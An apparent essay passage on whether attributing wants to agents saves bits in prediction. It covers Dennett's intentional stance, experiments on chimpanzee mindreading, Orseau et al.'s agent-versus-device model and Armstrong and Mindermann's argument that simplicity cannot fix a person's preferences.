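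Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and desires altogether with a better way of describing people. Dennett agrees that a detailed enough description of the brain would predict things we now dismiss as noise, but he doubts it would be compact enough to use. Someone could settle this dispute by producing a theory of the brain that predicts people better than "want" does, by enough to justify its length, and gives its predictions before the person acts.

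### Predicting the result but not the moves

Chess also shows that knowing a player's goal can help predict the outcome of a game even when you can't predict the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what he expects to see if he believes that Garry Kasparov is a better player than some grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to predict either player's moves, and his best guess about the next move would be the same for both. But he expects Kasparov to win, because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and thinks he is strong enough to achieve it.

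This prediction saves very few bits. A game has three possible results, so even a perfect forecast saves at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, per game compared with treating them as equally likely. Suppose Kasparov wins 60% of the games, draws 35% and loses 5%. A forecaster who knows these figures saves about 0.4 bits a game on average, so a 300-bit definition would need more than 750 games to save as many bits as it takes to write. Recording the moves as well doesn't raise the 1.58-bit limit on what the belief about the result can save, because the moves determine the result.

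Knowing that a player wants to win can help much more with predicting moves. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out about 90% of the legal moves. If the player always chooses from the remaining tenth and the forecaster gives each of those moves equal probability, she saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per move. A 300-bit definition would then have saved more bits than it takes up by Kasparov's 91st move, which falls in his third game if each game has 40 moves. But the forecaster also needs a way to tell good moves from bad ones, which takes more bits.

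Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. If he would otherwise have thought a thousand destinations equally likely, knowing what his friend wants reduces his log loss by about 10 bits. He doesn't need to know where the drive starts, whereas a physical simulation would need the starting point, the traffic and the state of his friend's brain to reach the same conclusion. The simulation would also predict every turn, and log loss weights a bit about a left turn the same as a bit about whether Yudkowsky catches his flight.

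## When do wants predict better than a list of reactions?

A forecaster can avoid both the word "want" and a simulation of a person's atoms by listing reactions, such as "at the door she turns left" and "at the pillar she goes straight on". The habit table in the worked example was such a list, and it was shorter than the "want" program until the woman reached her seventh room. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when to replace such a list with a hidden state that explains the reactions, and computer scientists have more recently turned the question into a calculation.

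### Thirst

In 1959 the psychologist Neal Miller compared two explanations of how rats seek water by counting the links each needs between causes and effects. Going without water, eating dry food and getting an injection of salt solution each make a rat drink more, press a lever for water more often, and tolerate more bitter quinine in the water before it stops drinking. A list of reactions needs nine links, one from each of the three causes to each of the three effects. If the causes all produce thirst, and thirst produces the effects, six links are enough.

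Connecting n causes directly to m effects takes n × m links, while connecting them through an intermediate variable takes n + m. With two causes and two effects, both methods take four links, and with a single cause or a single effect, the variable adds one link. But with ten of each, the variable reduces the number of links from 100 to 20.

To compare this saving with the cost of a definition, suppose each link takes b bits to write down and defining the variable takes C bits. The variable makes the description shorter when

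b · (nm − n − m) > C.

In Miller's example, using "thirst" instead of linking each cause directly to each effect saves 24 bits, at 8 bits per link. If defining "thirst" takes 300 bits, the concept shortens the whole description only when it connects more causes and effects. With equal numbers of each, eight are enough, saving 384 bits, while seven save only 280.

The six links also rule out some patterns that the nine links allow. If a salt injection makes a rat drink more than dry food does, and all three effects increase with thirst, the injection should also make the rat press the lever more often. If it doesn't, one variable can't explain all three effects. Someone who learns that a new cause, such as a hot room, makes rats drink more can also expect them to press the lever more, while someone with only a list of reactions has to observe each effect separately.

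"Want" can connect causes and effects in the same way. A bad night, the smell of a café and a long meeting ahead might each make the woman more likely to walk to the coffee machine, buy beans or ask a colleague to bring her a cup. "She wants coffee" needs fewer links than a list of reactions if these effects rise and fall together, but not if each cause has its own effects.

### What apes know about each other

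The same argument came up in a dispute about chimpanzees. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees use other animals' mental states to predict what those animals will do, an ability psychologists call mindreading. Chimpanzees might instead learn only which behaviour follows which.

Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, treats mindreading as a special kind of behaviour-reading, because an animal can only recognise another's state of mind from its behaviour and surroundings. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, describes his view as saying that a mindreader groups different-looking behaviours together because they share an unobservable state. An ape with the concept "sees" could connect many cues, such as open eyes or a transparent barrier, to many responses, such as leaving food alone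 or begging for it.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello in 2000 and 2001. A low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one competed for food, some of which only the low-ranking one could see. The low-ranking chimpanzees avoided food that the dominant could see or had seen someone hide, and went for food that the dominant hadn't seen. In later experiments with different cues, chimpanzees treated a person as unable to see when the person faced away, had closed eyes or stood behind an opaque barrier.

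Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected that this can't show mindreading. A mindreader has to use the same visible cues as a behaviour-reader, so a rule about the dominant's posture, head and line of sight explains any success that "the dominant can see the food" explains. Philosophers call this the logical problem. Both sides also appeal to simplicity. Supporters of mindreading say that one concept replaces many rules, while Povinelli and Vonk say that the mindreader needs all the behavioural knowledge and a belief about minds as well. The supporters are counting links and Povinelli and Vonk are counting variables, and a measure in bits would have to include both.

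*On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* discusses another version of the simplicity argument, according to which an animal is less likely to both have mental states and reason about them than to have them without reasoning about them. The paper reports the philosopher Elliott Sober's reply that nobody has justified this claim. The rule that "A and B" is never more probable than "A" doesn't justify it, because the two hypotheses exclude each other.

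Sober's *Black box inference* (1998) proposed testing models with an intermediate variable against models without one, and he later suggested a test for chimpanzees, described in Andrews's *Snipping or Editing?* (2016). In earlier experiments, chimpanzees stealing food preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Each preference could come from its own learned association. Sober's test gives the same animals both tasks close together. If one belief about what the competitor will notice causes both choices, an animal that picks the opaque tunnel should be more likely to pick the quiet trapdoor. If the associations are separate, the first choice should not help predict the second once we know what the animal has in front of it.

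The correlation would also save a forecaster bits. Suppose each chimpanzee makes the stealthy choice 80% of the time in each task. If the choices are independent, predicting both takes 1.44 bits per animal on average. If one variable completely determines both, we can infer the second choice from the first, so the total is 0.72 bits.

Andrews doubts that the test would separate mindreaders from behaviour-readers. A behaviour-reader could have a concept that covers both sight and sound without being about minds. Her example is "detects", as in litmus paper detecting acid. An ape that has stolen food successfully only when nobody detected it could choose both the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor to avoid detection. A behaviour-reading model of this ape would contain as many learned associations as a mindreading model. Akaike's criterion, a standard method for choosing between models that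 penalises each adjustable number, would therefore not favour the mindreading model.

An experiment proposed by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes has the same difficulty. A chimpanzee wears two pairs of goggles, finds that it can see through the red pair but not the blue, and then has to predict how others wearing them will behave. It has never watched anyone else in the goggles, so it seems to need the idea that others will see what it saw. But Andrews answers that the chimpanzee may have learned only that wearers of blue goggles can't do things.

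Povinelli and Vonk hold that mental concepts mostly help humans explain behaviour and add little to predicting it. But Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling...*, accept a definition that narrows the disagreement. On that definition, an animal has a variable for another's mental state if it treats different-looking behaviours that result from the same state as instances of one abstract class. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* calls Whiten's intermediate variable the closest thing to a criterion for settling the dispute that the researchers could find. By 2005 both sides agreed that chimpanzees sort what they perceive into categories, and Andrews (2005) took the remaining issue to be whether any of those categories are psychological.

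For a forecaster, that issue matters less than the links. A variable with exactly the same causes and effects gives the same predictions whether we call it "sees" or "detects". If we follow Lewis and define mental terms by the role they play, a variable that played the whole role of "sees" would be that concept. Halina argues that the logical problem is just Hempel's theoretician's dilemma applied to apes, since a critic can replace any theoretical variable with the observations that lead scientists to it. The replacement still has to include all those observations, so the number of links matters.

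According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015), the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck applies model selection to the chimpanzee's own model of behaviour and argues that this answers the logical problem and reveals an advantage of mindreading. An ape that has to learn six links instead of nine should need less experience, but Andrews's example shows that a concept like "detects" could give it the same advantage.

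### A probability of being an agent

Miller's count requires data already sorted into causes and effects. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares wants with reactions directly on a record of behaviour. It treats a system as a box that receives an input and gives an output at each step. A "device" is a rule that gives probabilities for the next output, based on the inputs and outputs so far. An "agent" is a system described by its utility function, and a planner works out what it should do.

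They don't assume that the observer knows which device or which agent the system might be. On the device side, they give each rule d a prior weight w_d and add up the probabilities that the rules assign to the outputs y, given the inputs x:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x).

The agent side needs an extra step because real agents make mistakes. For each utility function u, the planner finds the best move at every point. The model assumes that the agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, where ε is the error rate. If several moves are equally good, they share the probability equally. Since the observer doesn't know ε, the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1. For a record with r right moves and w wrong ones, the average is

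∫ (1 − ε)^r · ε^w dε = 1 / [(r + w + 1) · C(r + w, w)],

where C(r + w, w) is the number of ways to choose which of the moves were wrong. If there is only one best move at each step and the agent makes it 36 times in a row, the average probability is 1/37, or a log loss of 5.2 bits. Someone who knew in advance that it would make no mistakes would have lost nothing. A record with mistakes costs more, because the model also has to predict when they happen and which wrong move the agent makes.

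Adding up the results for all the utility functions, weighted by their priors, gives the agent side's total M_g(y | x). The two sides start with equal prior probability, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | data) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The log odds in favour of "agent" are therefore the device side's log loss minus the agent side's. This is the rule from the worked example, except that neither side starts with a penalty for the length of its general machinery.

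The paper uses informal examples from Dennett to show what the comparison should do. A falling stone follows a parabola, and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it takes that path instead of another, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

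The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. This network can choose strong moves without searching ahead, so it only reacts to the position. Listing its reactions means listing a huge number of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A description in terms of wants can therefore suit a system that does no planning. The example is weaker evidence that wants help with prediction, because an observer who knows the goal can forecast the network's moves only if they can work out good Go moves.

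### Six paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a simulated triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four balloons. The possible goals are to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon, so naming a goal takes 2 bits.

A device can react only to its last move and to what is in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 contexts. With four moves to choose from in each context, there are 4²⁴, or about 10¹⁴, deterministic devices. Specifying one takes 48 bits, as many as a habit table needs for a room of 24 squares.

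The device side doesn't have to pick one in advance. It starts by giving each move a probability of 1/4 in every context and then learns from what the triangle does. If a context has come up T times and the triangle made a certain move k of those times, the device side gives that move a probability of

(k + 1) / (T + 4)

the next time. A new context therefore costs 2 bits. After ten identical moves in the same context, the next one costs only 0.35 bits. The list of reactions costs little if the triangle keeps doing the same thing in a few contexts, and much more if it turns left at one wall and right at another that looks the same.

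Here are the results, converted to bits:

| Path | Loss as a device | Loss as an agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | nearly 300 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 121 | 104 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 29 | 66 | at least 30 million to 1 for device |
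| Changing goals on the way | 93 | 44 | about 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| 100 random steps | 204 | 208 | about 12 to 1 for device |

A simple reaction predicts the triangle's wall-following path far better than any of the four goals does, though the figures disagree about how much better. The two losses imply odds of about 100 billion to 1, but the posterior printed beside them implies about 30 million to 1. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" already describes what the triangle does, without saying that it "wants to avoid walls".

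A goal can predict an agent's path better than a list of reactions even when the agent takes an inefficient route. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. Predicting those steps by random guessing would have taken 132 bits. The list of reactions reduced that by 11 bits, and the goal reduced it by 28. The balloon was hard to reach, and a list of reactions didn't easily account for a path that got there at all.

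On the random path, guessing would have taken exactly 200 bits, fewer than either description. The 92% probability of "device" therefore means only that the list of reactions was a less bad description than the goals were. The method has no third category for behaviour that neither reactions nor goals predict.

One path headed towards one balloon but turned towards the green one before reaching the first. With a single fixed goal, the agent side's loss was 133 bits, and the odds favored "device" by about a trillion to 1. A second method allows the goal to change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Because changes become less likely over time, this adds at most log₂(t + 1) bits to the loss for an agent that never changes its goal, or about 6 bits after 60 steps. A change at step 30 adds about 7 bits, including 2 to specify the new goal. Allowing goals to change reduced the agent side's loss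 from 133 bits to 44.

The model could also detect changes of goal along the way. For a while its output showed that the triangle was no longer heading for one of the balloons, but not which of the others it was heading for. It gave the green balloon a high probability only after the triangle had entered the middle corridor. A forecaster would have to use the concept this way, because she has to predict the next step before she knows where the path will end.

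The researchers chose these paths themselves, and most are easy for people to classify. The experiment shows that the calculation gives sensible answers in clear cases. The researchers suggest comparing it with people's judgements but didn't do so. They could also have used a stronger device side, such as a table with a separate entry for each square. That table could give different reactions to two walls that look alike, and the agent side might not have beaten it by as much.

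### The planner's missing cost

The agent side starts at one bit because the priors are equal, and its goal adds two more. The calculation doesn't count any bits for the planner, the map it uses or the definition of a best move. It also leaves out parts of the device side, such as its six kinds of cell and its rule for learning from counts, but these are probably much simpler than a planner that can find a route through a maze.

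Even the lambda-calculus planner described earlier, which only chooses between two acts, took 82 bits. If the agent side's machinery took 82 bits more than the device side's, every "agent" verdict in the table would become "device", because the largest margin is 49 bits. The concept could still be useful, since it needs to be defined only once. If the difference were 300 bits, 31 paths like the straight route to the magenta balloon would make up for it, provided each saved another 10 bits. Later paths might save less, because a device side that remembered earlier paths would start with reactions it had already learned.

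For observers who can already plan, it makes sense not to count the planner toward the complexity of an explanation that uses wants. People, for example, can already work out how someone would get to a coffee machine. Orseau and colleagues allow the prior to depend on an observer's background knowledge and computing limits, so their probability is relative to that observer. An observer with only a minimal language would get a different probability.

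### Agents rewritten as devices

The grid experiment could distinguish agents from devices because a table of 24 contexts is too small to contain a planner. Orseau and colleagues note that this changes if the device side uses a Solomonoff prior over all programs. Some of those programs contain an interpreter that computes what an agent would do from a description of it. As in the invariance theorem, any agent can then be rewritten as a device whose description is longer by at most the length of the interpreter.

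Suppose the interpreter, including the planner and whatever it needs to know about the environment, takes c bits. Since the device side contains a copy of every agent with c bits added,

−log₂ M_d ≤ −log₂ M_g + c.

The odds in favour of "agent" can therefore never exceed 2^c to 1, however long we watch. If we also count the c bits needed to describe the planner, which were left out on the agent side, the odds are at most even. With a Solomonoff prior on the device side, any evidence for "agent" over "device" thus comes from leaving out those bits.

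Wants can still help a predictor in this situation. Some device-side programs plan towards a goal, and those may predict the woman's movements best. But the probability of "agent" no longer measures how useful the concept of "want" is, because that concept now appears on both sides.

A speed prior penalises the interpreter more heavily, because it also counts the time that planning takes. This causes the opposite problem. The prior now penalises the device side for planning time, while the agent side still uses the Bellman equation without penalty. That equation defines the value of a position as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and solving it gives the planner its best moves. If any device can be represented as an agent, everything may then look like an agent.

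To compensate, the researchers suggest changing the prior weight of a utility function u of length ℓ(u) from 2^(−ℓ(u)) to 2^(−2ℓ(u)). A 2-bit goal then counts as 4 bits and a 48-bit goal that merely copies a table of reactions counts as 96, so the change barely affects simple goals but heavily penalizes such copies. They give this only as an example and don't derive the factor of two. The change also penalizes the length of the goal, although the agent side's advantage was that the planner's computing time wasn't counted.

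### Many goals for one system

Simon McGregor, who co-wrote *Agents and Devices* (as Simon McGregor McGill), has since raised a more basic difficulty. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) suppose that an observer knows a system's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. They then ask which goals and beliefs would make that policy the best one.

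In their framework, success is an event that can happen at any step, and the agent tries to maximise the probability that it happens at least once. An interpretation combines a success condition with the environment the system supposedly believes it is in. The observer may adopt any interpretation for which the system's policy is optimal, even if the supposed environment is nothing like the real one.

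Every policy is optimal under at least one interpretation of the system's beliefs and goals. For example, if the system cannot succeed whatever it does, every policy is trivially optimal. One can also prove that a policy is deterministic exactly when some interpretation makes it the *only* optimal policy. To construct such an interpretation for a given deterministic policy, suppose the system believes that any departure from the policy will make success impossible. The triangle that follows walls can then be interpreted as an agent that believes it can never succeed unless it turns at each wall.

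McGregor and colleagues call the result a no-go theorem "in a sense", because it means that deterministic agents don't form a special class of systems that we could recognise by their behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) describes *Agents and Devices* as assuming that agents and devices are already well-defined classes. McGregor and colleagues question whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents this way, even in principle.

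The theorem matters less once we count bits, because a goal that copies the triangle's reactions is no shorter than the list of them. Orseau and colleagues also accept from the start that we can describe any physical system by its goals or by its reactions, and ask only how much sense each description makes.

But the theorem does show how much their answer depends on which goals the observer allows. None of the four goals on their agent side reproduced a device. Suppose instead that half of that side's prior weight went to goals that each reproduce one deterministic device, in the same proportions as on the device side. The agent side would then give any record at least half the probability that those devices give it, so the odds for "device" could never exceed 2 to 1. An observer can reach odds of nearly 300 million to 1 that a device produced the running in circles only by giving such goals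 very little weight.

An observer who also doesn't know what the system believes has even more interpretations to choose from. The earlier example of the woman walking to the station had the same problem, but the grid experiment avoided it by giving the planner the true map. In economics, utility functions that represent a consistent set of preferences usually differ only by simple changes of scale. McGregor and colleagues find that the interpretations they study can differ much more.

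They also show that goals affect how a forecaster should update the beliefs she attributes to someone. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once. On the first step it has a 90% chance of succeeding and moving to room X, and a 10% chance of failing and moving to room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. To succeed on the second step, it must do act A in X or act B in Y. A forecaster who updates the agent's beliefs in the ordinary way and assumes that it still wants to succeed will expect A, because the agent is probably in X. But if the agent is in X, it has already succeeded, so its choice matters only in Y and it should choose B.

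The forecaster can get this right by updating the agent's beliefs as if it had failed so far, or by changing the goal so that a second success no longer counts. The first method can't be used in some cases where the agent has limited memory. For example, a driver who can't remember which exits he has passed may do best by turning off at random, and no belief attributed to him for that policy updates in the required way.

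McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which interpretations are better or more natural. They suspect the answer involves the limits on an agent's memory and computation. Another possibility is to rank interpretations by length. A forecaster who uses the shortest one loses no accuracy, because interpretations that imply the same policy make the same predictions.

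## Does simplicity reveal which preferences someone has?

Unlike a forecaster, someone who wants to do the woman a favour, such as buying her a coffee or a train ticket, needs to know which interpretation of her behaviour is correct. A short model of her preferences may predict her behaviour well but get those preferences wrong. The comparisons of "want" with guessing, habits and physics were only about prediction.

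Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity can't identify the right preferences. They study inverse reinforcement learning, a field of machine learning in which a program infers people's utility function from their behaviour, often so that a machine can pursue it on their behalf. These programs usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the program has to infer their planner as well, meaning the process that turns their preferences into actions.

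### Every utility function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann pair a planner p with a utility function u, and call the pair compatible with someone's policy π if p(u) = π. Like McGregor and colleagues, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more data can't help.

They then prove that for every policy π and every utility function, some planner maps that utility function to π. Their one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever utility function it receives.

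Suppose the woman has two options when she leaves the office, the café and the station. She goes to the café on evenings when she can smell coffee and to the station on other evenings. It takes 2 bits to state this policy, one for each kind of evening. A friend might say that she wants the early train but can't resist the smell. Here is the friend's reading with four others that fit equally well:

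| Reading | Utility function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| The friend's | Train 1, coffee 0 | Picks the higher score, but goes to the café if she smells coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Café if she smells coffee, station if not, whatever the scores |
| Greedy | 1 for the act her policy prescribes, 0 for the other | Picks the higher score |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for the act her policy prescribes, 0 for the other | Picks the lower score |
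| The friend's, reversed | Train −1, coffee 0 | Picks the lower score, but goes to the café if she smells coffee |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Each puts the whole policy into one half of the pair and almost nothing into the other. She wants nothing if the indifferent pair is right, while the greedy pair implies that she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. The last row reverses both halves of the friend's reading: she wants to miss the train, but she is so bad at getting what she wants that she catches it whenever there is no smell of coffee.

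A helper who misreads her preferences can do real harm. Suppose her scores range from −1 to 1, so the worst mistake makes her lose 2 points. If the helper tosses a coin to choose between buying a coffee and a ticket, her expected loss is at most 1 point. If the helper favours either purchase, her expected loss is higher under some utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is a utility function under which the loss is at least half of the largest possible one.

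### What the degenerate pairs cost

Learners can often get around results like this by preferring short descriptions. The policy could also continue in endless ways beyond the observed behavior, and simplicity helps choose among those. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity helps much less in choosing among pairs of planners and utility functions.

Applying the planner to the utility function in any compatible pair produces the policy, and adding a few symbols to the policy turns it into a degenerate pair. A degenerate pair is therefore never much longer than the shortest compatible pair. A goal that merely copies behaviour saves no bits in prediction, but this is not a disadvantage here, because every compatible pair has to contain the information in the policy.

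To state this formally, they call a language c-reasonable if converting a pair into any of the three degenerate pairs, or reversing both its halves, adds at most c bits to its length. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair, and that a pair and its reversal differ in length by at most c bits. The proof depends mostly on the definition of a reasonable language, and they don't give a value for c. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft asked for an upper limit on a similar constant, according to the reviews on the machine-learning conference NIPS's page, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

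Using the lambda calculus and Tromp's binary code, we can work out by hand how much longer the indifferent pair can be than any other compatible pair. We write a pair as λz. z p u. Applying this to λx. x gives p u, which is the policy, so the policy's shortest expression, π, is at most 6 bits longer than any compatible pair. The indifferent pair is λz. z (λu. π) O, where O gives every act in every situation a score of 0, and it is 20 bits longer than π. It is therefore at most 26 bits longer than any other compatible pair. A prior based on these lengths gives odds of at most 2²⁶ to 1, or about 67 million to 1, against the reading on which she wants nothing. Since all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, watching her can't change those odds.

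Reversing a pair can leave its length unchanged. The 82-bit planner described earlier chooses whichever of two acts, a and b, leads to the higher score. If we swap a and b in its output, it chooses the lower-scoring act (except in ties) and is still 82 bits long. Giving the train 1 and coffee 0 also takes as many bits as giving coffee 1 and the train 0. In this small language, "she wants coffee and chooses well" and "she wants to avoid coffee and chooses badly" therefore have the same prior weight.

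These results depend on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in some languages the sensible pair has the code "0" and every other pair is extremely long. They know of no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but they think any reasonable one can express operations such as finding a maximum or adding a minus sign in a few symbols.

Counting computation time doesn't help much either. The paper's appendix covers one measure that penalises running time much as the speed prior does and a harsher one that adds the running time itself to the length. The indifferent pair does well on both because its planner ignores the utility function and just runs the policy. The greedy pair looks slower because its planner has to score every act, and each score requires running the policy. With two acts, that doubles the time, which adds only one bit under the milder measure. If the planner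 can read the utility function's source code, it can detect that the function is a copy of the policy and run the policy only once.

Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the utility function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others. In a later discussion, Armstrong said that two bits would be enough to rule out the three degenerate pairs. Others nearly as bad would then replace them, and ruling those out too would in effect mean specifying the sensible pair by hand.

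### Is the sensible pair any longer?

A degenerate pair can be close to the shortest without being the shortest, so simplicity would still favour the friend's reading if that reading were the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to show that pairs people would find reasonable are well above the minimum length. They only conjecture this, giving three mostly qualitative arguments.

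They begin with how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible pair has to include the strength of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also implies how far the person falls short of her own goals in every situation. That shortfall is always zero in the indifferent and greedy pairs, and the same at every step in the anti-greedy pair.

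People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some participants in a study of rational choice changed their minds after hearing an argument. In our example, a colleague might say that the woman prefers coffee to the early train but forgets about coffee unless she smells it. This sounds as reasonable as the friend's reading but gives her the opposite preference. Choosing between the two readings takes information that isn't in the policy.

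Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these arguments show the sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest description of the policy. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to generate it might be to apply the sensible planner to the sensible utility function. The indifferent pair would then contain the sensible pair plus some extra symbols.

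In the lambda calculus, if the shortest expression for the policy is p u, the sensible pair is 6 bits longer than the policy and the indifferent pair is 20 bits longer. Simplicity would then favour the sensible pair by 14 bits, or about 16,000 to 1. If the sensible pair were more than 20 bits longer than the policy, simplicity would favour the indifferent pair.

Armstrong answered with an argument about biases. Let B be the list of how far the person falls short of her goals in each situation. The sensible pair determines both the policy and B, so its length is at least roughly

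K(π) + K(B | π),

where K(B | π) is the length of the shortest program that computes B from the policy's shortest description. He compared this to two compressed files that contain the same picture, one of which also contains a second, complicated picture. The file with two pictures has to be larger unless someone can easily derive the second picture from the first.

Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong needed to prove. If the shortest description of the policy is p u, someone could read the planner and utility function off it and compute B with very little extra code. Armstrong granted that such a shortcut might exist, but argued that it probably doesn't because nobody has found one. This is weak evidence, because nobody has the shortest description of a human policy either. The reviewer who asked for a limit on the constant had also called the draft's assumption about B strong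 and unjustified, but found the explanation in the authors' response convincing.

Even if Kokotajlo is right about the degenerate pairs, his argument doesn't cover the reversed pair. He argued that similar complexity isn't the same as equal complexity, and that a search for simple theories would find a theory before it found the same theory with a twist added. But the reversed planner isn't the original with something added, and both are 82 bits long, so a search by length won't necessarily find the sensible one first.

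Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity is insufficient, though for other reasons. He expected the shortest account of human behaviour to have many parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a utility function, so people would have to debate which parts to respect and which to correct. He also described someone who says they care about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously and to ineffective charities. We can explain this with a real concern for the poor and a long list of failings, or more briefly with a wish to look generous. If we accept the shorter explanation, we are using simplicity to infer preferences, which isn't enough if the longer one may still be true.

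### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo also argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning would imply that simplicity can't help physicists find the real laws, though most people think it can. Physicists describe the history of the universe as laws applied to initial conditions. Someone could instead propose empty initial conditions and a law that the whole history happens, or take the whole history as the initial conditions and add a law that does nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest description of the history.

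Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, accepted part of the comparison. He pointed out that nobody needs to split a policy into a planner and a utility function, or a history into laws and initial conditions, to predict what will happen. The split matters for counterfactuals, questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Kokotajlo's example is whether anyone would have launched nuclear weapons if someone had posted the launch codes on the internet. If the only law is that the actual history happens whatever the initial conditions, posting the codes would have changed nothing.

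Shah thought physics might still allow a useful split, because it may really work by simple laws that stay the same when the initial conditions change. He would be astonished if people had a utility function in their heads that drove their behaviour in the same way. He also argued that many pairs are about as complex as the correct one, so the chance that the correct pair is the shortest is close to zero. Kokotajlo replied that a search for short descriptions doesn't choose at random. That is a fair answer if the correct pair generates the others, but the reply gives no reason to think it does.

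Another commenter found a more important difference. A law of physics takes the state of the world at one moment and gives the state at the next, so a single history contains a huge number of examples of the law. A planner turns a whole utility function into a whole policy, but we see only one policy per person and never see the utility function behind it. To learn the planner in the same way, we would have to give the same person different utility functions and see what she did with each.

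### Preferences as a stance

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity, so a physicist who believed in the angels would still make the right predictions. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but the difference between them matters to anyone who tries to satisfy those preferences.

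A commenter there gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning. He might want the coffee, or he might prefer to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. The commenter's second example is someone who has never tried heroin but would act as though he wanted more if he did. An observer could conclude that he has wanted heroin all along and is making a mistake by avoiding it. With suitable planners, this reading and the ordinary one predict the same behaviour, but only a helper who accepted the first would buy him heroin.

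In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong concludes more generally that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett's intentional stance is for predicting behaviour, while Armstrong's "preference stance" is for finding out which preferences to satisfy, and an interpretation that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other. He even thinks that an observer with every available fact about human behaviour could conclude, without being wrong, that people are fully rational.

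People do seem to predict each other better when they attribute sensible preferences and biases. Armstrong suggests this is because evolution gave us machinery for empathy, which uses our own goals to predict other people's behaviour. Because we already have this machinery, we can attribute sensible preferences and biases with little effort. An observer without it would need a long description, as with Thor and the lightning.

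A reader called Veedrac objected that the theorems are about mathematical functions, not people. A temperature scale can use larger numbers for hotter things or for colder things, and neither scale is much simpler than the other, but some things are still hotter than others. Veedrac argued that people likewise really do like some things more than others, even if the sign of a utility function is arbitrary.

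The temperature analogy works if something besides behaviour determines the direction of the scale. With temperature, we can check whether ice melts. Veedrac suggests that a person's conscious states could play this role for preferences, since a sufficiently knowledgeable observer could tell happiness from suffering. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would attribute any specific set of preferences to us. If Veedrac is right, what someone wants depends on facts about her mind that the policy leaves out, which is compatible with the theorems.

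Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how such facts could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings and tens. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. The two utility functions are exact opposites, which illustrates the familiar difficulty that different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same action.

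If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while another would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But reading the code helps only if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. With a human Alice, we would have to work out what her brain states represent.

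### Learning "want" from examples

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, suggested that an observer doesn't need to fit people into the planner-and-utility form. He compared the observer to a new factory worker who hears a colleague say that the big machine is "flooping". When it floops, the machine usually makes a certain noise and has a loose belt or a gear out of place. After enough examples, the worker knows roughly what flooping is, although some cases remain unclear even to the colleague.

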